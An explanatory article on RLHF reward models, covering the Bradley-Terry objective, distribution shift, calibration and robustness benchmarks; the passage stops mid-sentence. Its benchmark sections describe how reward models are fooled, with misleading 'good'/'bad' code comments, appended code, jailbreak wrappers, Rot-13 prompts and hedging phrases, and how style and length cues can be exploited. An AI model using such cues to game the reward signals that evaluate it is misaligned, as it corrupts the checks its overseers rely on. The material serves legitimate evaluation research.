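# Reward models under distribution shift, and whether latent factors show what they reward

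## What a reward model learns, how its inputs shift and what a decomposition claims

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses people like better. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to increase its scores. They also use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to filter training data.

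In each of these jobs, the score is used in place of a human judgement. How reliable is it when the prompts, responses or labellers differ from those in the training data? Can splitting the score into parts show what the model rewards? The answers to both questions depend on how training produces the score.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model. The preferred response is denoted y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻.

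To turn such labels into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, derives the training objective from it in a few lines. Suppose every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Write each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), so that the score rᵢ can take any value, and divide top and bottom by exp(rᵢ). The result is

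P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Each pair's effect on the network during training is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong response, so pairs it already ranks well contribute little and misranked pairs contribute the most.

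The Bradley-Terry formula is more a convenience than a theory of how people choose. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it is unnecessary, because later optimisation only needs the reward model to put responses in the right order, and other objectives can achieve that too. Their argument covers ranking but not the probabilities, which matter for judging how sure the model is.

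The usual network is a language model with its last stage replaced. Ordinarily that stage converts an internal vector into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). In a reward model a linear head takes its place and converts the vector into a single number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here h is the hidden state, the vector of activations the network computes at the final token of the response; w is a learned vector of the same length; and b is a learned constant. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at all earlier tokens, both in training and in use. Information about a long response can therefore affect the reward only through h, which has 4,096 entries in a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model.

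### The constant that training leaves free

Take any reward model r and add to its scores a quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, giving r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For a pair of responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The constant cancels, and since the loss depends only on this difference, r and r′ have the same loss on every dataset of preference pairs. The constant b in the linear head is the simplest case, but c(x) may also differ by any amount between prompts. The training objective therefore gives no evidence that a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that evaluators should look at accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour, and should not read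 the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

c(x) does not affect which of several responses to one prompt scores best, because it shifts all their scores equally. But it can affect filtering a dataset that spans many prompts, because it can lift every response to one prompt above every response to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this effect on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses per prompt and a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 for each response. They pooled all the responses and kept the top 30% by score. Then they subtracted from each score the reward model's average score on separately generated answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, yet the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across all six of their main reward models.

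So in practice, the offset that the loss leaves undetermined carried some information about which prompts had good responses, even in models trained only on pairs. The largest fall occurred in one of those models. The offset presumably comes from features that the network shares across prompts, but the experiment does not establish its source. A loss that fits ratings directly, such as squared error, determines the offset because it penalises any shift away from the rated level.

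### Three ways for the data to change

To produce a labelled pair, someone asks a question, one or more systems answer it, and an annotator chooses between the answers. Each of these steps can change between training and use. Data count as in-distribution if they resemble the training set in all three.

Prompt shift is a change in the questions, and response shift is a change in the answers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used translation to create both in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. Their reward model was for English summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarise. For prompt shift, they translated that text into French and left the two candidate summaries in English. For response shift, they left the text in English and translated both summaries into French. They kept the original label in both cases, assuming that the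 better summary stays better in translation.

Preference shift is a change in the dataset, the annotators or the criteria behind the labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic Helpful. Both datasets are about helpfulness, but HelpSteer3 contains graded judgements from several annotators, while Anthropic Helpful records only a choice between two responses. The study also uses a third helpfulness dataset, UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4 ratings.

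In a pure preference shift, the texts stay the same and only the annotators change. Moving between public datasets almost always changes the texts too. For example, the preferred response averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the prompts differ in length by a factor of more than three. Le and colleagues therefore treat their test as a compound shift and don't attribute the failures they find to any single cause.

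### Accuracy and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, calls this the "win rate" and counts equal scores as errors. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on pairs, but only about 25% of the time on RewardBench 2, where each item has four responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses this benchmark to test reward models. An accuracy of 60% is poor on pairs but well above chance on four-response items.

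Calibration concerns the probabilities. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each pair a predicted probability, and the larger of the two values, p or 1 − p, is the model's confidence in its choice. A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. Out of 100 pairs with confidence 0.8, it should rank 80 correctly. To measure the departure from this ideal, evaluators sort the n pairs into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

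ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m and the other two terms are averages over that bin. LeVine and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. With only two responses the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so in effect half of those bins do the work.

A reward model's calibration can change while its accuracy stays the same. Doubling every score leaves each ranking unchanged but raises a predicted probability of 0.62 to 0.73. A low calibration error also does not guarantee that confidence is informative. A model with a confidence of 0.7 on every pair and an accuracy of 70% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot distinguish safe judgements from doubtful ones. For this reason, and because binned calibration error depends on how the bins are drawn, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give priority to other measures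 in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They study language models that judge answers by stating a probability that each is correct. They prove that two new domains can have identical score distributions, and differ from the original domain by the same amount in their share of correct answers, while the calibration error is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Measuring the change in one overall rate therefore cannot replace checking calibration directly.

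### Why two accuracies do not subtract

Suppose a reward model scores 79% on its own test set and 61% on another. We can attribute the whole 18-point drop to the shift only if the two test sets are equally hard and have equally clean labels.

Label noise alone can produce a large gap in measured accuracy. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, a model that agrees with the correct labels at rate a will have a measured accuracy of a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε. For a = 0.9, this is 86% when 5% of the labels are wrong and 74% when 20% are, even though the model is equally good in both cases. Noise also distorts calibration, since it makes a model that is rightly 90% confident appear overconfident. Difficulty has a similar effect, because any model has less room to do well on a dataset of near-equal responses.

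Le and colleagues' figures show the size of the problem. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original labels of each of the three helpfulness datasets and tested each copy on all three. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over three training runs.

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
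| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76 | 72.64 | 71.47 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26 | 64.67 | 77.31 |

In the top row, the HelpSteer3 model's accuracy is 18.4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. But a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.64% there, 11.7 points more than the HelpSteer3 model. The other 6.7 points reflect the difference in the accuracy that models reach on each dataset when trained on it.

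Subtracting a model's score on new data from its score on its own test set can also understate the loss. The Anthropic Helpful model scores 72.64% on its own test set and 71.47% on UltraFeedback, a drop of only 1.2 points. A model trained on UltraFeedback scores 77.31% on the same test, so the gap that matters is 5.8 points. Subtraction can also rank models incorrectly. The HelpSteer3 model drops 5.8 points from its own test set to UltraFeedback, but it is still more accurate on UltraFeedback than the Anthropic Helpful model.

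Le and colleagues call this comparison the target-ceiling gap. It is the accuracy of a model trained on the target dataset minus the accuracy of a model trained on another dataset, both measured on the target's test set. This is much better than subtraction along a row, but "ceiling" is too strong a word. The training sets range from about 18,000 pairs in HelpSteer3 to 115,000 in Anthropic Helpful, and a reference model trained on less data may fall further short of the achievable accuracy. Altering the same test pairs, as in the translation experiment, avoids the need for a reference model but assumes that the labels are still correct after the alteration.

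### A score written as a sum of factors

None of these measures reveals what the model responds to. For that, researchers try to rewrite the score as a sum,

r(x, y) = w₁a₁(x, y) + w₂a₂(x, y) + … + w_K a_K(x, y),

in which each activation a_k measures how strongly factor k is present in the response and each weight w_k fixes how much it counts.

Take three factors with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), and suppose that someone has labelled them "correct facts", "detail" and "courtesy". Response A has activations (2, 0, 1) and response B has (0, 3, 1). Then

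score of A = 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2
score of B = 1.0 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7

and the probability that A wins is σ(0.5), or about 0.62. The terms also give a reason: correct facts put A ahead by 2.0 and detail pulls it back by 1.5. Courtesy adds 0.2 to both scores and has no influence on the choice. If the courtesy factor always took the same value for all responses to a prompt, its weight could be 0.2 or 20 without any effect on the loss. It would be another instance of the free constant c(x).

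A score is easy to write in this form, because the linear head already does so, with the entries of h as activations and those of w as weights. Nadaf (2026) splits the score differently in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. A transformer builds its final hidden state by adding up the outputs of its blocks, so the product of w with each block's output gives that block's contribution to the reward. A network of 32 layers yields 65 such terms plus a constant, and they sum to the score exactly if one treats the final normalisation step as part of w. The library also supports a version with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses h as a few active features from a large dictionary. That sum is only approximate, because the autoencoder does not reproduce h perfectly. Since many different decompositions give the same score, a correct total is weak evidence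 that the terms mean anything. To serve as an explanation, a decomposition has to meet three further requirements, and it can meet any of them while failing the others.

A decomposition's labels must be readable, meaning that someone who knows only a factor's label can predict which new responses will activate that factor strongly. A factor that responds to cited sources in some texts and to bullet points in others fails this test, even if its label sounds clear.

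A decomposition must be faithful, meaning it correctly predicts how the score changes when the named property or component changes. In the example, if an editor cuts detail from response B until the detail activation falls from 3 to 1, the decomposition predicts a score of 0.7 for B and a probability of 0.82 that A wins. If the actual score differs, perhaps because the edit also removed some facts, the label "detail" misdescribes the model.

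An exact sum does not guarantee that a decomposition is faithful. Nadaf ranked the blocks of two public reward models by their contribution to the score, then by how much the score changed when a block's activations for one response in a pair were replaced with those for the other. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Replacing a block's activations also changes what other parts of the network compute, and a contribution measured in a single pass does not include that effect. The result covers only two models, and swapping activations can put a network into states that no real text produces, but it is still reason enough to test faithfulness by intervention rather than infer it from the sum.

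Finally, the same factors must reappear, apart from changes of order and scale, when developers retrain the model from another random start or on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. Otherwise the labels describe only one training run. Even overall scores vary between runs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings, the old and new versions agreed on which response was better in only 81 to 85% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. A factor can also reappear without being a good one. In the three helpfulness datasets of Le and colleagues, the preferred response is the longer one in 56 to 59% of pairs, so a factor for length alone could appear in every run.

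## Translated, scrambled and reworded text

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran a translation experiment, an early attempt to measure a shift by altering test pairs and scoring them again. Their reward model is long out of date, but the study is still worth examining for its pattern of calibration errors and for its detector of unfamiliar inputs, which has a weakness that is easy to find from the Bradley–Terry loss.

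### Summaries in four languages

OpenAssistant, an open-source project, built the reward model on a small text encoder called DeBERTa-v3-large. The test data came from Summarize From Feedback, a collection of human choices between two summaries of the same text. The model's training data also included this collection. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the source text, the summaries or both into French, German or Spanish, one language at a time. The figures below are percentages averaged over the three languages.

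| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the source text lowered it by 2.0. The choice of language made little difference. With translated summaries, accuracy ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

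Surprisingly, translating the source text improved calibration, which a rough calculation explains. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, this model's average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs and 86% on the translated summaries, even though it made many more mistakes on the latter. On translated source texts, its average confidence fell to about 81%. Its accuracy fell less, so the gap between the two narrowed.

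Translation gives only one size of shift, so LeVine and colleagues varied the size by damaging the English text at random. Each word had a set probability of being deleted, having a word inserted beside it or being replaced with a random English word. At a probability of 50%, "looking forward to hearing your thoughts" became "forward to divi-divi murem your thoughts". They repeated the experiment ten times with different random damage.

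Light damage to the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, and calibration got worse. Under heavy damage, confidence fell quickly too, and calibration became better than on the original English. This happened because the model's confidence depends only on the size of the difference between the two summaries' scores. Light damage leaves large differences, but more of them favour the wrong summary. As damage makes both summaries more like random words, their scores move closer together and confidence drops towards 50%, which is about the accuracy one would expect on nonsense.

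Good calibration on heavily damaged text is not very useful, because the model is only guessing. Mild damage is more dangerous, and ordinary foreign-language text falls within that range, since the results for translation resembled those for a damage probability of about 15%. LeVine and colleagues suggest that multilingual text in the encoder's original training data let the model treat French much like slightly odd English, but they did not test this.

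Damaging the source text had surprisingly little effect. Even when the source was entirely random words, the model's accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. Random words give the model nothing to check a summary against, so much of its accuracy must have come from the summaries alone, presumably from their fluency, length or general plausibility.

### What the energy score detects

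A user who cannot prevent unfamiliar inputs would at least like a warning about them. LeVine and colleagues borrowed one from research on classifiers, the energy score, because it needs only a model's outputs. For a prompt x with responses y₀ and y₁, it is

S = −log( exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁) ).

Lower rewards give a higher energy. A user picks a threshold and treats any pair with energy above it as out-of-distribution. The idea is that training raises the scores of familiar inputs, so unfamiliar ones should score low.

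LeVine and colleagues report two measures of how well this works. The first is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair has a higher energy than a randomly chosen unshifted one, where chance is 50%. It was 63.1% when only the source texts were translated, 72.8% when only the summaries were, and 77.1% when both were. The second is the false positive rate at 95%. By the usual convention, this is the share of translated pairs accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of the English pairs. It was 71.5% when only the source texts or only the summaries were translated and 60.2% when both were, so the detector missed about three in five translated pairs even in the easiest case. It did better on heavily damaged text, which a simple spelling check would also catch.

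The formula also has a problem that no better threshold can solve. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves a free constant c(x) for each prompt. Put r + c(x) in place of r, and the energy becomes

S′ = −log( exp(c(x)) × [exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁)] ) = S − c(x).

Adding a constant to both scores on a prompt changes the energy by the full amount of the constant, but leaves the preferences, the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. For example, if one pair has scores of 2 and 1 and another has scores of 0 and −1, their energies are −2.31 and −0.31, and a threshold of −1 flags only the second pair. Subtracting 3 from both scores on the first prompt raises the first pair's energy to 0.69, so the detector now flags that pair too and ranks it as more unusual than the second. The predicted probability that the better response wins stays at 0.73 for both pairs.

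The constant can change the detection rates a great deal if it varies between prompts, but has no effect if it is the same for every prompt, because the threshold can move with it. An English text and its French translation are different prompts, so the loss doesn't constrain the difference between their constants, and the AUROC for translated source texts could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%. When only the summaries are translated, both versions share a prompt and therefore a constant. But the AUROC compares pairs across prompts, so a constant that varies widely from prompt to prompt would still push it towards 50%.

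None of this makes the measured rates wrong. The network shares features across prompts, and in this training run those features gave translated pairs somewhat lower scores. Adding a constant to all of an ordinary classifier's outputs does not change its predicted probabilities either, yet the energy score often works on ordinary classifiers. LeVine and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence, which does not depend on c(x), as a detector, and it did worse at spotting damaged text. This suggests that some of the useful signal is in the overall level of the scores, which preference pairs do not determine. A developer who retrains a reward model therefore has to test the detector again, even if the new model's accuracy is identical.

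A more practical problem is that the energy is always within 0.69 of the negative of the higher reward, so the detector is nearly equivalent to flagging a pair when both responses score badly. It would flag two poor English summaries but miss an unfamiliar response that the reward model wrongly scores very high, which is the error that matters most when an optimiser is searching for high scores.

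The study covers only one small model, one task and three European languages that machine translation handles well. Translation errors could also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the reward model. LeVine and colleagues say that random word damage does not represent any real shift, and that the original label may no longer hold once most of the words have changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later tested the same OpenAssistant model outside its usual domain, on grade-school mathematics problems. It did no better than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when both were of ordinary length.

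### Rewording a benchmark that models had nearly solved

By the end of 2024, the best reward models reached at least 95% accuracy on *RewardBench* (2024), a public test set of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) suspected that some of this accuracy came from overfitting to the benchmark. They altered its items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, and tested ten of the highest-ranked public models. Seven of these give each response a score, as reward models usually do, and the other three are language models that read both responses and name the better one.

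The alterations fall into three families:

- Controlled transformations follow fixed templates. They include adding quotation marks around the text, appending a random web address, and quoting the correct response ahead of the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Another encodes the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.
- Naturalistic transformations imitate noise in real inputs, such as typing errors, speech-recognition errors and paraphrases, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote. One of them swaps letters for Unicode characters that look the same on screen but have different codes.
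- Targeted transformations apply to code, mathematics or safety. For example, they add misleading comments to a program, or wrap a harmful request in a well-known jailbreak prompt.

Wu and colleagues judge a model by how it ranks the two responses, not by their raw scores, because some alterations make text worse. A response in quotation marks may deserve a lower score, but if both responses have them, the ranking should not change. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after eight of the alterations for four scoring models and one language model, Skywork-Critic-70B, that picks the better response.

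| Alteration | Skywork-Llama-8B | URM-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Gemma-27B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters deleted | 91 → 88 | 85 → 85 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 72 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Lookalike characters | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Correct response quoted before prompt | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 83 | 79 → 64 | 95 → 81 |
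| Prompt in Rot-13 | 91 → 66 | 87 → 65 | 92 → 68 | 79 → 60 | 95 → 86 |
| Mathematics answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| "Bad" on correct code, "good" on wrong code | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| Other response's code appended | 93 → 15 | 86 → 13 | 96 → 39 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |

Typing errors did little harm to most models. Paraphrasing, which a person would barely notice, lowered these five models' scores by between 8 and 15 or 16 points. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, deleting characters lowered the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model's score more than the 8-billion-parameter one's.

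Accuracy fell most on code. When Wu and colleagues put the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a faulty one, eight of the ten models fell below chance. GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored lowest, dropping from 96% to 10%. Adding "bad" to both programs made little difference to most models, so the contrast between the comments caused the drop, not their presence. Seven models fell below chance when the researchers pasted each program after the other's final return statement, where it could never run.

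Other results below chance were more scattered. GRM-Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 28% with prompts in Rot-13, and to 19% with Rot-2, which shifts each letter by two places instead of 13. Jailbreak prompts lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy from 87% to 32% in one case, and that of Self-taught-evaluator-70B, one of the three language models, from 91% to 8%. A model that couldn't understand its input would be right about half the time, so one that is wrong nine times in ten must be responding to something that reliably leads it to the wrong answer, such as the word "good" or a request to play a character who never refuses.

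In RewardBench's mathematics set, every correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one gives it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so some of its original accuracy had come from recognising the box. InternLM2-20B's accuracy did not fall, which shows that a model can do well on these items without relying on the format.

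These results also limit what we can conclude about prompts from the Scale AI study. Rot-13, the quoted response and the jailbreaks change only the prompt, yet they did some of the worst damage in the test. Reward models are insensitive to prompts when a response's quality can be judged without the prompt, as with a well-written summary. When the right answer depends on what the user asked, shifting the prompt can do more harm than shifting the response.

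Some drops in accuracy reflect a missing skill, such as decoding Rot-13, rather than poor robustness. Paraphrasing both responses with one language model may also remove real differences in quality, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the rewritten text by hand. The results for lookalike characters and swapped formats are stronger evidence of poor robustness, because those alterations leave the content unchanged. On 18 of the 28 alterations, the scoring model with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate.

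### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to train the brittleness away. Nobody can list all the ways in which text might vary, so they used paraphrases alone and checked whether the benefit spread to the other alterations. Their training data, HelpSteer2, has human ratings rather than pairs. For each response y with rating s, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and the reward model minimised the average of

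(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the rating. The second, weighted by α (set to 10), penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the score is w × a, where a is a single feature of the response, and paraphrasing changes that feature by an amount d. The weight that minimises the loss is

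w = E[a s] / (E[a²] + α E[d²]),

where E stands for an average over the data. If paraphrasing never changes the feature, d is zero and the weight is what ordinary training would give. If the average squared change is a tenth of the average squared feature, then with α = 10 the weight halves. The penalty thus shrinks the influence of anything that depends on exact wording, which is why it could help against alterations that never appeared in training. It would do nothing about a spurious cue that survives paraphrasing, and length often does.

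The next table compares ordinary training with consistency training. "Altered" is the accuracy over all the applicable alterations, in per cent.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: altered | Consistency: original | Consistency: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

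Wu and colleagues correctly report that the method cuts the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard by roughly half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original items, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on the altered ones. On Safety the drop also shrank, from 9.2 points to 5.8, although the consistency-trained model was worse on both the original and the altered items. A useful gain has to raise accuracy on the altered items. The method raised it by 4.3 points on Chat, 3.6 on Chat Hard and 3.2 on Reasoning, but lowered it by 2.2 on Safety. HelpSteer2 contains no data aimed at safety, which may explain the loss.

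The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop from the other alterations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, but surprisingly, the drop from paraphrasing itself hardly changed, going from 6.6 to 6.4. So the penalty may work more by making the model less sensitive to surface detail in general than by teaching it what a paraphrase is. Simply adding the paraphrases to the training set with their original ratings helped less, raising accuracy on altered Chat Hard items from 54.1% to 54.6%.

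The more robust, consistency-trained reward model also chose better responses. It won up to 59% of comparisons when each model picked the best of 64 answers or supplied such picks for further training. However, the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so its preferences may have influenced both the training and the judgments.

### Pitting substance against style

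Rewording tests whether a reward model's ranking stays the same under changes that should not matter. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether a reward model prefers a correct answer in a plain style to a wrong answer in an attractive one. They did so because earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model could pass by recognising the stronger model's style.

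GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses in RM-Bench, both preferred and rejected. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. The safety items pair refusals with compliance, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers.

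GPT-4o then rewrote every response, so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three versions of the correct response against three of the wrong one make nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues sort these into three levels:

- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
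- Hard: the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

The differences in style are large. In chat, short correct responses average 40 tokens, and formatted wrong ones average 489. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply a 50.2% probability that the correct sentence is preferred to the short wrong one, and a 54.5% probability that the longer wrong version is preferred to the correct sentence.

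The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures how much style sways a model, and Normal accuracy measures how well the model detects errors when style is no help. The best overall model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%. One model in the top twenty, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, did better on Hard (69.4%) than on Easy (57.5%). It is a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as an implicit reward model. It did well on Hard partly because it favoured plain answers, and its Normal accuracy of 67.6% was unremarkable. High Hard accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model judges substance well.

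The labels are based only on correctness. Some users might prefer a detailed answer with one error to a correct 40-token answer, and for them the Hard level would be too strict. This objection is weaker in mathematics and code, where a wrong answer is usually useless however well it reads.

### Four answers instead of two

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced RewardBench with a harder test. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that accuracy on the original is close to saturation and that its design favours models trained on preferences from GPT-4. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in later training.

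RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which lowers the risk that models were trained on them. In every area except ties, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest.

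The ties questions in RewardBench 2 have several equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. A model should score every right answer above any wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. *Beyond Rubrics (2026)* leaves these questions out because they do not suit judges that must pick one winner, so published scores on RewardBench 2 do not always cover the same items.

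Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the right answer above three wrong ones. If a model ranked it above each wrong answer 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would rank it above all three only 73% of the time. The rest of the drop reflects harder material. The best model in their table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. Many strong models did far worse on those instructions. Skywork-Gemma-27B, one of the models in the reWordBench table, scored 37.5%.

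Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and compared scores on the two benchmarks. The scores agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models. Malik and colleagues took this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench, which fits what Wu and colleagues found when they reworded that benchmark.

Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the model picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The score was a much poorer predictor of which reward model would train a language model well.

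### Where newer models stand

A reward model can do well on RewardBench 2 and still prefer a worse response for its style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a widely used public set of preference pairs. It scored 77.4% on RewardBench 2, which would have placed it eighth in Malik and colleagues' table. On RM-Bench it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, no better than the models of 2024.

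They then tried to remove the bias without collecting new data. For each training pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard levels. They used these estimates to compute weights that should improve results on Hard and worsen them on Easy, then retrained the model. Averaged over five runs, Hard accuracy rose to 56.6%, while Easy fell to 73.6% and Normal to 69.1%. Style therefore affected the new model less, but the model was no better at finding errors. Because the weights were computed to change RM-Bench results, RM-Bench is a poor test of the new model. RewardBench 2 is a fairer test, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points.

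Developers can also address the problem with more and better data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million selected preference pairs and, according to Wang and colleagues, have the best published resistance to length and formatting on RM-Bench. One of them leads RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues tested that model in 2026, along with two other Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one model from the Allen Institute for AI and the old OpenAssistant model from the Scale AI study.

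For each mathematics problem, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, and then with a wordier correct one of about 480 words. A model with no length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. All five models showed a significant bias. The OpenAssistant model favoured the wordy solutions, as older reward models tend to. Several of the newer ones penalised them enough to score a shorter, incorrect solution higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The same overcorrection can raise a model's Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, so Hard accuracy alone would not reveal it.

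Harder content is a separate problem from style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that top reward models score only about 64% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Small changes in wording still matter. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also gave wrong answers higher scores when the hedge was left out.

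## Explicit, implicit and weakly supervised reward models on unfamiliar data

The public reward models on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 differ in size, training data and training method, so we cannot tell from their scores why one handles a shift better than another. Researchers who train their own models can vary one thing at a time. Two studies varied the way a language model turns a response into a score, and a third varied the source of the labels.

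### A reward without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model, called the policy, on preference pairs directly. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise

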